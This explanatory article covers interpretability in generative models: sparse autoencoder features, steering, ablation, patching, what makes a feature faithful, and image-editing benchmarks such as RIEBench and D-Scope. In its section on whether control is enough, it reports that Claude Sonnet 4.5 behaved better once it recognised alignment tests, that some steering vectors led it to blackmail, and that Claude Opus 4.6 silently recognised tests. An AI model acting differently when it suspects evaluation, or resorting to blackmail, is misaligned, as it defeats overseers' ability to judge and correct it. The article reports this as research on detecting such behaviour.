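# Controllable editing in generative media as a test of interpretability features

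## Generative models, features and steering

Interpretability is the study of which quantities inside a neural network carry which information, and how they lead to the output. In networks that generate pictures, music or text, researchers look for *features*, internal quantities that each seem to represent one concept, such as animal hair or the Golden Gate Bridge. They label each feature and often support the label with an edit, turning the feature up or down while the model is generating and checking that the output changes as the label predicts. The method is popular, but how much a successful edit proves about the model is not fully settled.

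In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) made edits of this kind in SDXL Turbo, a model that turns text prompts into pictures. They prompted it for a cinematic shot of a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party, and fixed the random noise it starts from so that a rerun would give the same picture. Then they changed one feature, number 2314 in a late block of the network. Increasing it added brown hair to the picture, and decreasing it reduced the grey hair. Local edits in this block left the rest of the image largely unchanged. Because the prompt and noise were the same in every run, the change to the feature must have caused the differences. Surkov and colleagues describe the feature as animal hair texture, but a label about hair colour would fit the edited pictures about as well.

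### How the models produce output

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input, or for one position in that input. Where activations occur depends on the kind of model.

The generator in a generative adversarial network (GAN) makes an image in a single pass. During training, a second network classifies images as real or generated, and the generator improves until its images are hard to tell from real ones. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a generator that uses 15 layers to turn 512 random numbers into a 256-by-256 picture of a kitchen. Each layer outputs a stack of maps, one per filter, and the numbers in those maps are the layer's activations. In an image classifier, a filter that is active on lampshades is responding to lampshades in the input. In a generator, the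 same activity comes before there is any picture, as Bau and colleagues point out, and is part of the computation that draws the lampshade.

A diffusion model starts from noise and removes it in steps. At each step, the same network estimates a cleaner image from the current noisy one and the prompt. SDXL Turbo needs one to four steps, while the standard SDXL model takes twenty or more. Both use a U-net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again. Eleven of its blocks bring in the text. In the blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, the grid has 16 by 16 positions, each with its own activation of 1,280 numbers. Many newer models instead use a transformer, which treats the image as a sequence of patches. In either design, the network computes new activations at every step, so anyone making an edit has to choose the steps as well as the layer and the positions.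 Surkov and colleagues found that edits starting late in the process preserve more of the original image.

An autoregressive model produces a sequence one token at a time. In a language model, a token is a word or a fragment of one. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (Singh, Cherep and Maes, 2025) studies MusicGen, a music model in which a token is about 20 milliseconds of sound. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and runs again. Each position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds its output to it. Most of the edits in these models act on that vector, which is 2,048 numbers long in the large MusicGen. Fixing the random seed helps less here than with a picture, because once an edit changes one token, the model computes every later token from different preceding tokens.

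### Units, directions and features

A *unit* is a single entry in the activation, either one neuron or one filter with its map. A *direction* is a vector of the same length as the activation that gives each unit a fixed weight. If the direction *d* has length one, the amount of it in an activation *h* is the projection *d·h*. A *feature* is a unit or direction that someone proposes to stand for one concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that a feature both predict the concept and causally affect it. In practice, people use the word for candidates whose causal role nobody has yet tested, and this looser sense is the useful one when the test itself is in question.

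Single neurons are the obvious candidates, and some do well. In one layer of the kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues matched 19 units to whole objects and 41 to parts of objects. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) repeats a well-known example of a neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies, so no single concept would be a good label for it.

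The usual explanation for why a single neuron responds to many concepts is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in small artificial networks. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for at most 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If most concepts are absent from most inputs, a network can give each concept its own slightly overlapping direction. It can then store more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

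This is still a hypothesis about large models, and mixed neurons can arise in other ways. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that perpendicular concept directions also produce mixed neurons if they are rotated away from the neuron axes, even without crowding. Steering involves looking for a direction under either account, so it matters little which is right. It matters more that some concepts do not seem to lie along a single direction. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat the linear picture as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

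### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that finds candidate directions without a list of concepts to look for. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes one number *s*ᵢ for each feature, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by a fixed vector *f*ᵢ, the feature's *decoder direction*, and adds up the results:

*h* ≈ *s*₁*f*₁ + *s*₂*f*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*f*ₙ

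This leaves out a constant vector. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature, its encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries of *h*, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. Training reduces both the squared distance between *h* and its reconstruction and a penalty on the sum of the *s*ᵢ. The penalty makes the code sparse. Surkov and colleagues instead keep only the *k* largest values and set the rest to zero. In both cases, people or language models label the features after training, usually by looking at the inputs on which a feature is most active.

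A toy example shows the arithmetic, using a three-dimensional space and a dictionary of four directions with invented labels.

| Label | Decoder direction | Encoder output for *h* = (3, 4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| stripes | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| orange | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| night | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |
| tiger | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |

The decoder rebuilds the activation from 2 of "night" and 5 of "tiger" as 2 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2). But 3 of "stripes", 4 of "orange" and 2 of "night" give the same activation. Training favours the description with "tiger" because its amounts add up to 7 rather than 9, which gives a lower penalty. This does not show that the large model itself works with tigers rather than with stripes and orange.

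Real dictionaries are far bigger, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on each token on average. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

### Steering, clamping, ablation and patching

*Steering* adds a direction to the activation during generation:

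*h′* = *h* + α*d*

Here *d* is often an SAE feature's decoder direction, and α sets the strength. In the toy case, adding 5 units of "night" changes the activation from (3, 4, 2) to (3, 4, 7), and the model continues from the changed activation. A strength of 5 is meaningless without a scale, so researchers set the strength relative to a measured value. Singh and colleagues scale it by the highest value the feature reaches on its top examples. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which steers diffusion transformers, scales it by the typical size of an activation at the same layer and denoising step. It also adds the direction only inside a mask, such as one covering a dress that should turn red.

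*Clamping* sets the feature to a chosen value *c*, whatever its value was before:

*h′* = *h* + (*c* − *s*ᵢ)*f*ᵢ

Clamping "night" to 10 adds 8 in the toy case, but would add nothing at a position where "night" was already 10. Steering with a fixed α would add the same amount at both. This form of the formula also keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture. Replacing *h* with the SAE's reconstruction would lose that part and change the output even if no feature were edited.

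The sloth edit was a third variant. Surkov and colleagues added 6 or −6 times the feature's current contribution, which has no effect where the feature is inactive. Adding −6 times the contribution leaves −5 times the original, so in the pictures with the feature "turned off", its contribution is strongly reversed rather than removed.

*Ablation* removes a feature, most simply by clamping it to zero. Removing "tiger" from the toy activation leaves (0, 0, 2). Bau and colleagues ablated whole units in a GAN that draws churches. Setting 20 tree units to zero removed more than half of the tree pixels, and the generator filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. They also switched on 20 door units. A door appeared in place of a window, but none appeared in the sky, so the effect of these units depends on what else the network is drawing at that spot.

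In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies some activations from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second run's output moves towards the first's. Surkov and colleagues used a version with SAE features. They generated a big-eyed pig and a big-eyed bunny from the same noise, then reran the bunny prompt with some of the pig's features added and some of the bunny's subtracted, and got an animal with visual traits of both. Plain patching has an advantage over steering because the model computed the inserted values itself, though on a different input, whereas steering with α can produce activations that never occur in ordinary use.

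Two other tools do not change the model's output. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in the model's activations. An *autointerpretability score* measures how well a language model can use a written description of a feature to predict when the feature is active.

### Why pictures and sound attract editing tests

People need no special training to judge whether an edit has turned a dress red, although checking a thousand such edits takes a benchmark. The steering strength α can also be varied gradually. If a feature is labelled "rose", roses should appear over a series of pictures as α increases, which is harder to match by luck than a single before-and-after pair. Varying the strength can also expose problems. In one example from Xu and colleagues, doubling it brought no further gain in the target region and nearly doubled the change outside it. Sound can be varied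 gradually too, but listening takes time. Singh and colleagues estimated that playing ten ten-second clips for each of some 655 active features from a single SAE would take about 18 hours.

*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024), a post from June 2024, made an early case for testing features by editing images. Daujotas trained an SAE on the CLIP embeddings of 1.4 million images. CLIP is a network that converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,280) that can be compared with a similar list for text. About 58,000 of the SAE's roughly 164,000 features were ever active, including features for golden retrievers and for two of something. To see what a feature did, Daujotas changed its value in an image's embedding, added back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, and passed the result to a diffusion model, Kandinsky 2.2, to generate a new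 image. Users of the public demo could move the subject of one photo into another, or change the time of day.

Daujotas also made an "icon" of each feature by applying it to one standard template picture at 7.5 times the highest activation found in the data. A human rater judged that 88% of 200 randomly sampled icons clearly showed the intended change. That is a high rate for a random sample, but the features were applied much more strongly than they occur in real images. The features that did not show up tended to concern text or fine compression artefacts.

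This set-up provides limited evidence about how a generator works, because CLIP does not generate images and the edits changed the input to Kandinsky rather than its internal activations. Surkov and colleagues, and later Xu and colleagues, applied SAEs to a generator's internal activations. Daujotas had the language model Gemini label each feature from its top images and its icon, which showed the effect of the edit, so the same edit could not serve as an independent check on the label. A reviewer rated 63% of a sample of the labels as good or great.

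## What it means for a feature to be faithful

Researchers call a feature faithful when its label correctly describes something in the model, but the word covers several claims that need different evidence. For example, a feature in an image generator might have the value *s* and the label "red".

| Claim | What it means for this feature |
|---|---|
| Detection | *s* is high when red is present and low when it is absent |
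| Control | raising or lowering *s* puts more or less red into the picture |
| Use | when the unedited model produces red, it does so by way of *s* |
| Uniqueness | *s* is the model's own unit, and no other description fits the evidence equally well |

Each claim needs some details before anyone can test it. Detection depends on the set of inputs and on where the red has to be, which in a generator can be the prompt, the finished picture or both. Control depends on the range of values and on the place of the edit. For example, the door units in Bau and colleagues' church generator produced a door on a wall but not in the sky. Use requires that something in the prompt or the noise raises *s*, and that the raised *s* helps make the picture red. Uniqueness always allows for trivial differences, such as the feature's scale or its place in the list.

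Parts of a car can satisfy some of these claims and fail others. The speedometer needle tracks the car's speed, but pushing the needle does not make the car go faster, so it satisfies detection without control. A tow rope can bring a stalled car up to speed, but on an ordinary drive it lies in the boot and neither tracks the speed nor helps produce it, so it satisfies control without detection or use.

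A part can pass both tests even if the system doesn't normally use it. Suppose a driving-school car has a second accelerator for the instructor, joined by a rod to the learner's. The instructor's pedal goes down whenever the learner speeds up, and pressing it makes the car go faster. But on an ordinary drive, the learner's pedal controls the speed and the instructor's only moves along with it. Similarly, a network could contain a direction that varies with redness and can push later layers towards red, even though the network ordinarily produces red pictures by another path.

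Uniqueness can fail even when the other three claims hold. A car's northward and eastward speeds fully describe its motion, but so do its northeastward and southeastward speeds. The tiger example above has the same problem.

Researchers also disagree about where to find a model's own units. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that they are mostly the network's ordinary neurons, and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier, were easy to interpret. That rose to 99 to 100% with ordinary improvements to the architecture and the same model size and training data. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it is right, an SAE feature could pass tests of detection and control and still be a summary of several neurons rather than a unit of the network.

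### Three levels of causal question

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, sorts such claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of questions: association, intervention and counterfactual. For example, to study politeness in a language model, let *h* be the activation at one layer and *y* the reply.

An associational question is about what occurs together when nobody interferes, such as whether polite replies tend to come with certain activations. Formally, it is whether *p*(*y* | *h*) differs from *p*(*y*). An interventional question is about what happens when an experimenter sets the activation to a chosen value *h̃* and lets the rest of the network run, which is written *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)). The speedometer shows why this needs its own notation. If the needle points to 100, the car is very probably going at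 about 100, but forcing the needle to 100 doesn't change the car's speed.

A counterfactual question is about one particular run. This reply was rude; would it have been polite if the activation had been different?

Evidence from one level does not settle a question at a higher one. Detection claims are associational and control claims are interventional. Use claims are about unedited runs, and the most specific ones ("this feature made this reply polite") are counterfactual. Uniqueness is separate from these levels and depends on how many rival descriptions fit the evidence.

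Joshi and colleagues take a strict view of what counts as counterfactual evidence. They consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have written if layer 5 had instead had the activation it produces for "The Colosseum is in". To answer this with Pearl's three-step method, one infers from the observed run everything else that determined the outcome, changes the activation, and runs the model forward with everything else held fixed. In their view, ordinary activation patching performs only the second step, because it includes no model of what to hold fixed.

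That objection seems too strict for a single activation in a network whose weights, prompt and random noise are all on record. When Surkov and colleagues reran the sloth prompt from the same noise, they literally held everything else fixed. The objection is stronger for concepts. To say what the picture would have looked like without the model's representation of hair texture, we need to know which activation counts as its absence and which related features should have changed with it, and we can't get either from a recording of the network.

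### What each kind of evidence supports

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that would answer a question if we could compute it perfectly. For a probe, the estimand is how accurately the probe can read politeness from the activations. For steering, it is how much the output changes at a given strength. Many misleading claims come from measuring one estimand and reporting another.

An *equivalence class* is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Repeatedly looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up will never reveal which one is magnetised, but a magnet will. Similarly, an intervention might settle a question that many more probes would leave open.

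In one worked example, a probe reads sentiment from layer 12 of a language model with 92% accuracy. This supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that the model represents sentiment there, because the probe could do just as well if the information were a by-product that no later layer uses. Autointerpretability scores are also associational. A high score supports the claim that the written description predicts when the feature is active, but doesn't establish how the feature affects the output.

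Different SAE dictionaries may reach about the same low training loss, so a low loss does not establish that a dictionary's features are faithful. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder with one internal variable for speech and another for music. If reconstruction is the only goal, a version that blends speech and music across both variables has exactly the same error. A sparsity penalty discourages many such blends but does not guarantee a unique dictionary.

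Some methods come with a guarantee. *Sparse shift autoencoders* train on pairs of inputs that differ in an unknown set of concepts, and under stated conditions they recover those concepts up to order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method cannot separate them. Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only what can be recovered from the activations. A feature can therefore be the only one that fits the method's assumptions even though the model does not compute with it.

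Steering reaches the interventional level. Joshi and colleagues discuss a steering vector *v* that reliably shifts a model's replies towards, for example, politeness. The evidence is that *p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h* + α*v*)) varies with α, which makes *v* a *control handle* on politeness. Researchers often describe such a result by saying that the model represents politeness. This is the stronger claim that *v* corresponds to an internal variable that the model uses to compute how polite to be.

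The same evidence would fit a vector that mixes politeness with formality, or one that produces polite wording by a path the model does not ordinarily use. It would also fit one of many vectors with the same effect, which other researchers have proved can exist in some settings. Joshi and colleagues suggest further tests of whether the vector works on new kinds of prompt, whether it changes little else, and whether edits with it combine as they should with the rest of the model's computation. Passing these tests would make the stronger reading more likely, though a vector that uses an unusual path could still pass the first two.

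The label can also be wrong at any level. Joshi and colleagues argue that a label applies to a feature only relative to the contrasting examples behind it. If every polite text in the set is also formal, "politeness" and "formality" fit equally well, and steering that makes replies both more polite and more formal will not show which label is right. Distinguishing them requires examples that are polite but informal. The sloth feature has the same ambiguity between hair texture and hair colour.

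Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. This figure is rough because the language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation under human oversight, the papers were not a formal sample, and the scheme assigned levels to verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely.

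### Representation and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) applies three philosophical criteria for representation to language models. The activations must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two criteria are close to detection and use. None of the three requires control, although intervening is one of the main ways to find out whether a model uses some information. They don't require uniqueness either, so two overlapping descriptions could both qualify.

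Carrying information is a weak condition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures it as mutual information,

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

where *H*(*X*) is the average uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains of it once *Y* is known. The measure is symmetric. The streets of Toronto carry as much information about a street map as the map carries about the streets, but nobody would say that the streets represent the map.

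Yetman also uses the map to make "use" more precise. The map carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it. Someone navigating with it relies only on the street information, so for them it represents streets and not ink. Someone who soaks up spilled milk with the map is using it, but not for the information it carries. Steering can fail similarly when a very large α pushes an activation far outside its normal range and the output changes for reasons unrelated to the feature's content. Yetman therefore looks for changes in behaviour that make sense given the supposed content, and for behaviour that holds up when circumstances change slightly.

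A feature can represent something even if the behaviour that depends on it is unsuccessful. A person who always holds a map upside down will reliably get lost, even though they have a map. In an editing test, a feature could likewise represent night even if the model draws night badly.

Harding's third criterion, possible error, is less obviously necessary, and Yetman's conditions do not include it separately. Suppose a feature labelled "dog" is also active on wolves in fog. One can count the wolves as mistakes, or relabel the feature "dog or wolf in fog" so that it makes no mistakes. This is the *disjunction problem*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) credits it to the philosopher Jerry Fodor and holds that any theory of representation has to deal with it. Detection data cannot solve it, because one can always widen the label to cover the false alarms.

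According to *Use and usability* (2026), a feature can be mistaken only once there is a task to perform or a format in which the information has to be usable. If a captioning model shown a wolf mentions the animal's owner and collar, its later layers are treating the wolf as a dog, which is some reason to call the dog feature's activity a mistake.

A generator often computes a feature before it produces the thing the feature is about. A "night" feature in an image model may be closer to an instruction to the later layers than to a description of anything, and an instruction goes wrong when the picture does not match it. Yetman deals only with states that are supposed to fit the world and leaves instruction-like states aside. In a generator, whether a label is right depends more on the feature's effect on the output than it does in a model that classifies pictures, so editing tests should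 count for more. They still do not establish that the model uses the feature, since an experimenter can insert an instruction that never occurs in an unedited run.

### Whether control is enough

One view is that interpretability should be judged by what people can do with it. Joshi and colleagues contrast *ontological faithfulness*, which requires an explanation to describe what is really there, with *instrumental adequacy*, which requires it to serve its purpose. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards practical results, though neither has given up on understanding models.

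Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why the Google DeepMind team stopped aiming at complete reverse-engineering. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, measuring progress by how well a sparse code reconstructed the activations, but found it hard to say what a lower error meant. They learned more from *proxy tasks*, concrete problems on current models that stand in for the problem they ultimately care about. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built from SAE features would generalise better to unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. They now think that changing an important behaviour through steering is better evidence than finding that an SAE feature is causally meaningful and appears to represent a concept.

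Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour in existing alignment tests had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. Nobody fully understood the mechanism, but Nanda and colleagues conclude that partial understanding was enough.

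Control was enough to build the vector, but the conclusion about the model needs more. The 8% is informative only if the vector worked by weakening the model's recognition of tests. If the vector made the model misbehave directly, the number is a product of the edit. Nanda and colleagues describe ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty. They also report that several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it resort to blackmail, as it did under other vectors, so equal control over what the model wrote about tests did not guarantee the same effect on what it did.

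Under the pragmatic view, a feature need not be unique, since any vector that works for the task is acceptable. The model need not use the feature either, unless the task depends on that use. Control still matters, and so does detection, which a monitor needs.

For much creative work, it is enough that an edit has a strong target effect and preserves the rest of the output well. Someone who wants a slider for warmer light in a picture has no reason to care how the model normally makes light warm.

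Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to other cases, so the evidence must rule out internal explanations that would produce the same success but fail elsewhere. They too cite SAE classifiers that failed on unfamiliar data, and they blame training data that did not determine which features should carry over. Nanda and colleagues argue that such failures show the value of proxy tasks, because proxy tasks revealed them. They also warn that a lie detector could do well on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions and still miss strategic deception. Both groups want wider testing and differ mainly over whether researchers must also state which internal explanations their tests rule out.

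Control is clearly not enough for some uses. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, concedes that fully understanding neural networks may be impossible but gives two reasons to try. Knowing the mechanism helps people choose between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour and predict when a fix will stop working. The post compares fixing a problem without understanding it to changing vaguely relevant settings in broken software until it runs again. A steering vector found by trial and error is much like that kind of fix.

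Investigations of past behaviour also need the use claim. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain networks fully and towards safety work that can be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of that work is finding out why a Claude model did something it should not have done, which Lindsey says often depends on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Reproducing the behaviour by steering is weak evidence here, because it shows only that a feature can cause the behaviour and leaves open whether it did so in the original case.

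A tool for investigating a model need not be trained specifically for faithfulness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training did not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. The researchers checked their case studies with independent methods, such as varying the prompt.

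Fewer uses need uniqueness, and some need it more than others. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may only require finding the right group of dimensions for a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires finding individual dimensions. Uniqueness matters most when someone treats a dictionary as a complete list of the model's features. An engineer who finds no trumpet feature in an SAE and concludes that the music model doesn't represent trumpets is assuming that the SAE's dictionary is the one the model uses. Another SAE trained on the same activations might contain a trumpet feature.

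## How an editing test is run and scored on images

An editing test on an image model compares images generated with and without one change inside the model. The researcher chooses a feature, fixes the prompt and the starting noise, marks the region that should change, and adds the feature's decoder direction there at several strengths. The test gives one score for target effect and another for preservation. These scores are hard to interpret without controls that show what an irrelevant edit would score. Every step involves choices, some of which can make a feature look better than it is.

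### From a feature to an edited picture

D-Scope, a method from Xu and colleagues, searches an SAE for one feature that matches a phrase such as "red dress". For each feature, it collects the 64 generated images in which the feature is most active and cuts out a small patch around the most active position in each. SigLIP 2, a network similar to CLIP, converts the patches into embeddings, and D-Scope averages these, weighted by activation, to get one embedding per feature. It then picks the feature whose embedding is closest in direction to the phrase's embedding. The method needs no written feature labels because it uses the patches instead.

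A search for "red dress" can return a feature that is active on dresses of every colour. Xu and colleagues therefore also tried a contrastive search, which subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and searches with the difference.

The prompt matters because a feature may work only in a suitable picture, as with Bau and colleagues' door units. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) steered FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image transformer. Their anime-style feature changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". They give examples of steering rather than scores, so it is hard to tell how common this is. The D-Scope benchmark tries each concept with ten prompts, five that leave the attribute open and five that specify a competing one, such as a green dress.

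For the edit itself, a segmentation model called SAM 3 outlines the dress in the unedited picture. The generator then runs again from the same prompt and noise, with this change to the activation *h* at denoising step *t* and position *p*:

*h′*(*t*, *p*) = *h*(*t*, *p*) + *M*(*p*) · ρ · *R*(*t*) · *û*

*M*(*p*) is 1 on the dress and 0 elsewhere, and *û* is the decoder direction rescaled to length one. *R*(*t*) is the typical length of an activation at that layer and step, which Xu and colleagues measured on 200 unedited pictures. The strength ρ therefore sets the length of the edit as a multiple of the typical activation length. If *R* is 50 and ρ is 0.2, the edit adds a vector of length 10 at every position on the dress. The benchmark tries ten values of ρ, from 0.05 to 1.5. At 1.5 the added vector is 50% longer than a typical activation, which is far outside the network's normal operating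 conditions.

Shabalin and colleagues steered only the first five of seven denoising steps, because steering all seven left noticeable artefacts. Xu and colleagues steered every step, but two of their three generators have only one step.

### Target effect and preservation as numbers

Most studies score the target effect with a network such as CLIP or SigLIP. Both are trained on captioned images to give matching images and text similar embeddings. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Even good matches score far below 1, so a raw score is hard to interpret without another score to compare it with.

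Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o write a caption for each feature in one block of SDXL Turbo, based on images in which the feature was active. They then generated pictures from an empty prompt with only that feature switched on in the block, and measured the CLIP similarity between each picture and the feature's caption. The average was 0.19, nearly as high as the 0.21 for the images in which the feature was most active. Random images scored 0.12 against the captions, and images that the model generated from the caption itself scored 0.25.

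This is fairly good evidence for the labels, because GPT-4o wrote them without access to the edited pictures. In Daujotas's study, by contrast, the labelling model was shown the effect of the edit. But the random images are an easy baseline to beat. A stricter test would compare each caption with pictures made by switching on other features, because those would share any look the procedure gives to all its pictures.

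Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to one region. They crop both pictures around the dress, measure the SigLIP similarity of each crop to "red dress", and subtract:

gain = *S*(edited crop, "red dress") − *S*(original crop, "red dress")

The common measure of preservation is LPIPS, which passes two pictures through an image-recognition network and measures how far apart the network's internal activations are. Identical pictures score 0, and larger values mean a bigger visible difference. LPIPS does not distinguish between intended and unintended changes, so the score depends on which part of the picture is compared. Surkov and colleagues compare whole pictures, so even a perfect edit from a bunny to a pig is penalised for changing the bunny. Xu and colleagues measure only the area outside the mask, after widening the mask by 12 pixels.

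Preservation also depends on where in the network the edit takes place. Surkov and colleagues compared the average colour change in regions where a feature was active with that in regions where it was inactive. At a strength of 5, features in the block that handles style changed the active regions by 68.6 and the inactive ones by 21.9, on a scale with a maximum of 765. In the block that handles composition, the figures were 101.4 and 78.7. A feature for the layout of a scene can hardly change one corner without affecting the rest, so a poor preservation score there may be due more to the concept than to the feature.

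### RIEBench

RIEBench, which Surkov and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the pig-and-bunny edit described earlier into a benchmark. It tests whether moving features from one run of SDXL Turbo to another also transfers a visual property. Each case has two prompts that differ in one respect, and a segmentation model outlines the relevant object in both resulting images.

To decide which features to move, Surkov and colleagues average each feature's activity inside the outline and divide by the total for all features. They rank features by the difference between the two pictures:

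rank score = share of activity in the pig − share of activity in the bunny

If a feature makes up 4% of the activity in the pig and 1% in the bunny, its score is 0.03. Both the number of features moved and the strength vary, and one run might move 160 features at normal strength.

The prompts come from an existing benchmark for image editing and cover nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Surkov and colleagues checked the pictures and outlines by hand and kept 296 cases, 20 to 47 of each kind. They plotted CLIP similarity to the edit prompt against LPIPS distance from the original image. A better method reaches a higher similarity for the same amount of change.

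The test compared SAE features with two baselines. One moves the activations of individual neurons, of which each block has 51,200, from one run to the other. The second moves the block's raw activations without decomposing them. SAE features did better than both baselines in every category except deleting an object. A common failure in deletion was that the object moved elsewhere in the picture, which makes sense because the prompt still named it.

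Surkov and colleagues also call the raw baseline "highly effective". At normal strength, moving more SAE features gets closer to moving the raw activation, except for the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Much of the effect of these edits therefore comes from the activations, and any other accurate decomposition would produce it too. The SAE adds the ability to move only part of an activation. Its lead over neurons is the more relevant result, since it suggests that SAE features divide the activation more usefully.

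Features in the composition block had strong visible effects when Surkov and colleagues edited them by hand, but the ranking seldom selected them. This is probably because the two prompts in a pair are nearly the same, so the two pictures share much of their composition and the activity of its features differs little. The ranking selects features whose activity differs, and these need not be the ones with the largest effect. A low count in RIEBench is therefore weak evidence that a block matters little.

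The benchmark also provides little evidence about individual labels, because it selects features by their activity, without using their descriptions, and often changes many at once. A good result supports the dictionary as a whole, but it would be the same if half the labels were wrong.

### D-Scope

D-Scope comes closer to testing a single feature against a description. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two image transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, using five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the input. They steered with the 30 SAEs from a middle layer. They also reused the SANA-Sprint SAEs on SANA, the slower model that SANA-Sprint was derived from. The benchmark has 1,000 cases, with ten prompts for each of 100 concepts. The concepts cover colour, material, texture, local appearance, and state or shape, such as an open umbrella.

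A gain in SigLIP similarity is hard to interpret alone, so Xu and colleagues compared D-Scope with a steering direction built from more information. They generated a second picture from a prompt that specified the red dress, took the difference between the average activations on the dress in the two pictures, and steered with that difference under the same mask and strengths. This *dense* direction can use every part of the activation, whereas D-Scope is limited to one SAE feature and does not use the second picture. The table gives the results with contrastive search.

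| Generator | Gain with dense direction | Gain with one feature, best SAE | Share of dense gain, best SAE | Share of dense gain, average of 15 SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 0.0388 | 0.0334 | 86% | 79% |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 0.0290 | 0.0226 | 78% | 69% |
| SANA | 0.0348 | 0.0300 | 86% | 82% |

These shares are high for a single feature found using a phrase. Colour and texture were easier to steer than state and shape.

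Contrastive search gave a higher average gain in the target effect than direct search in all 45 comparisons, but it did not reliably preserve the rest of the image better. The change outside the mask became smaller with 14 of the 15 SAEs on Nitro and 8 of 15 on SANA-Sprint, but larger with all 15 on SANA. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because they select a feature by what activates it, which is evidence for detection rather than control, while the damage depends on what its decoder direction adds to the network.

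Reconstruction was an even poorer guide to whether a dictionary was useful. One SAE on an early layer of Nitro explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations, but only 1.5% of its 18,432 features, or about 280, had been active in the last 256,000 training tokens. In a sample of 184 features, only one was active in enough images to be searchable. Xu and colleagues did not steer with this SAE, so it shows only that a dictionary can reconstruct activations almost perfectly even when nearly all of its features go unused.

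### Missing and weak controls

The steering benchmark compares single-feature edits against no edit, the dense direction and a new prompt. It has no random-direction control, which would push the activations just as far in a direction unrelated to the concept. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from choosing the right feature.

On Nitro, one SAE had only 373 searchable features for the 100 concepts, yet its average gain was 0.0162, or 56% of the dense gain. Another had 18,189 searchable features and reached 0.0185, or 64%. Perhaps a few broad features, such as one for red things, are enough to edit many concepts. Or pushing in almost any direction, tried at ten strengths, may give a fair part of the gain. Testing a random direction under the same mask would separate these explanations with little extra compute.

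Xu and colleagues did run a control in a separate experiment on removing artistic styles. For each style, they found one associated feature and multiplied it by a negative number wherever its value passed a threshold. A classifier then judged whether the style was still there. For the control, they applied the feature and settings for a different style.

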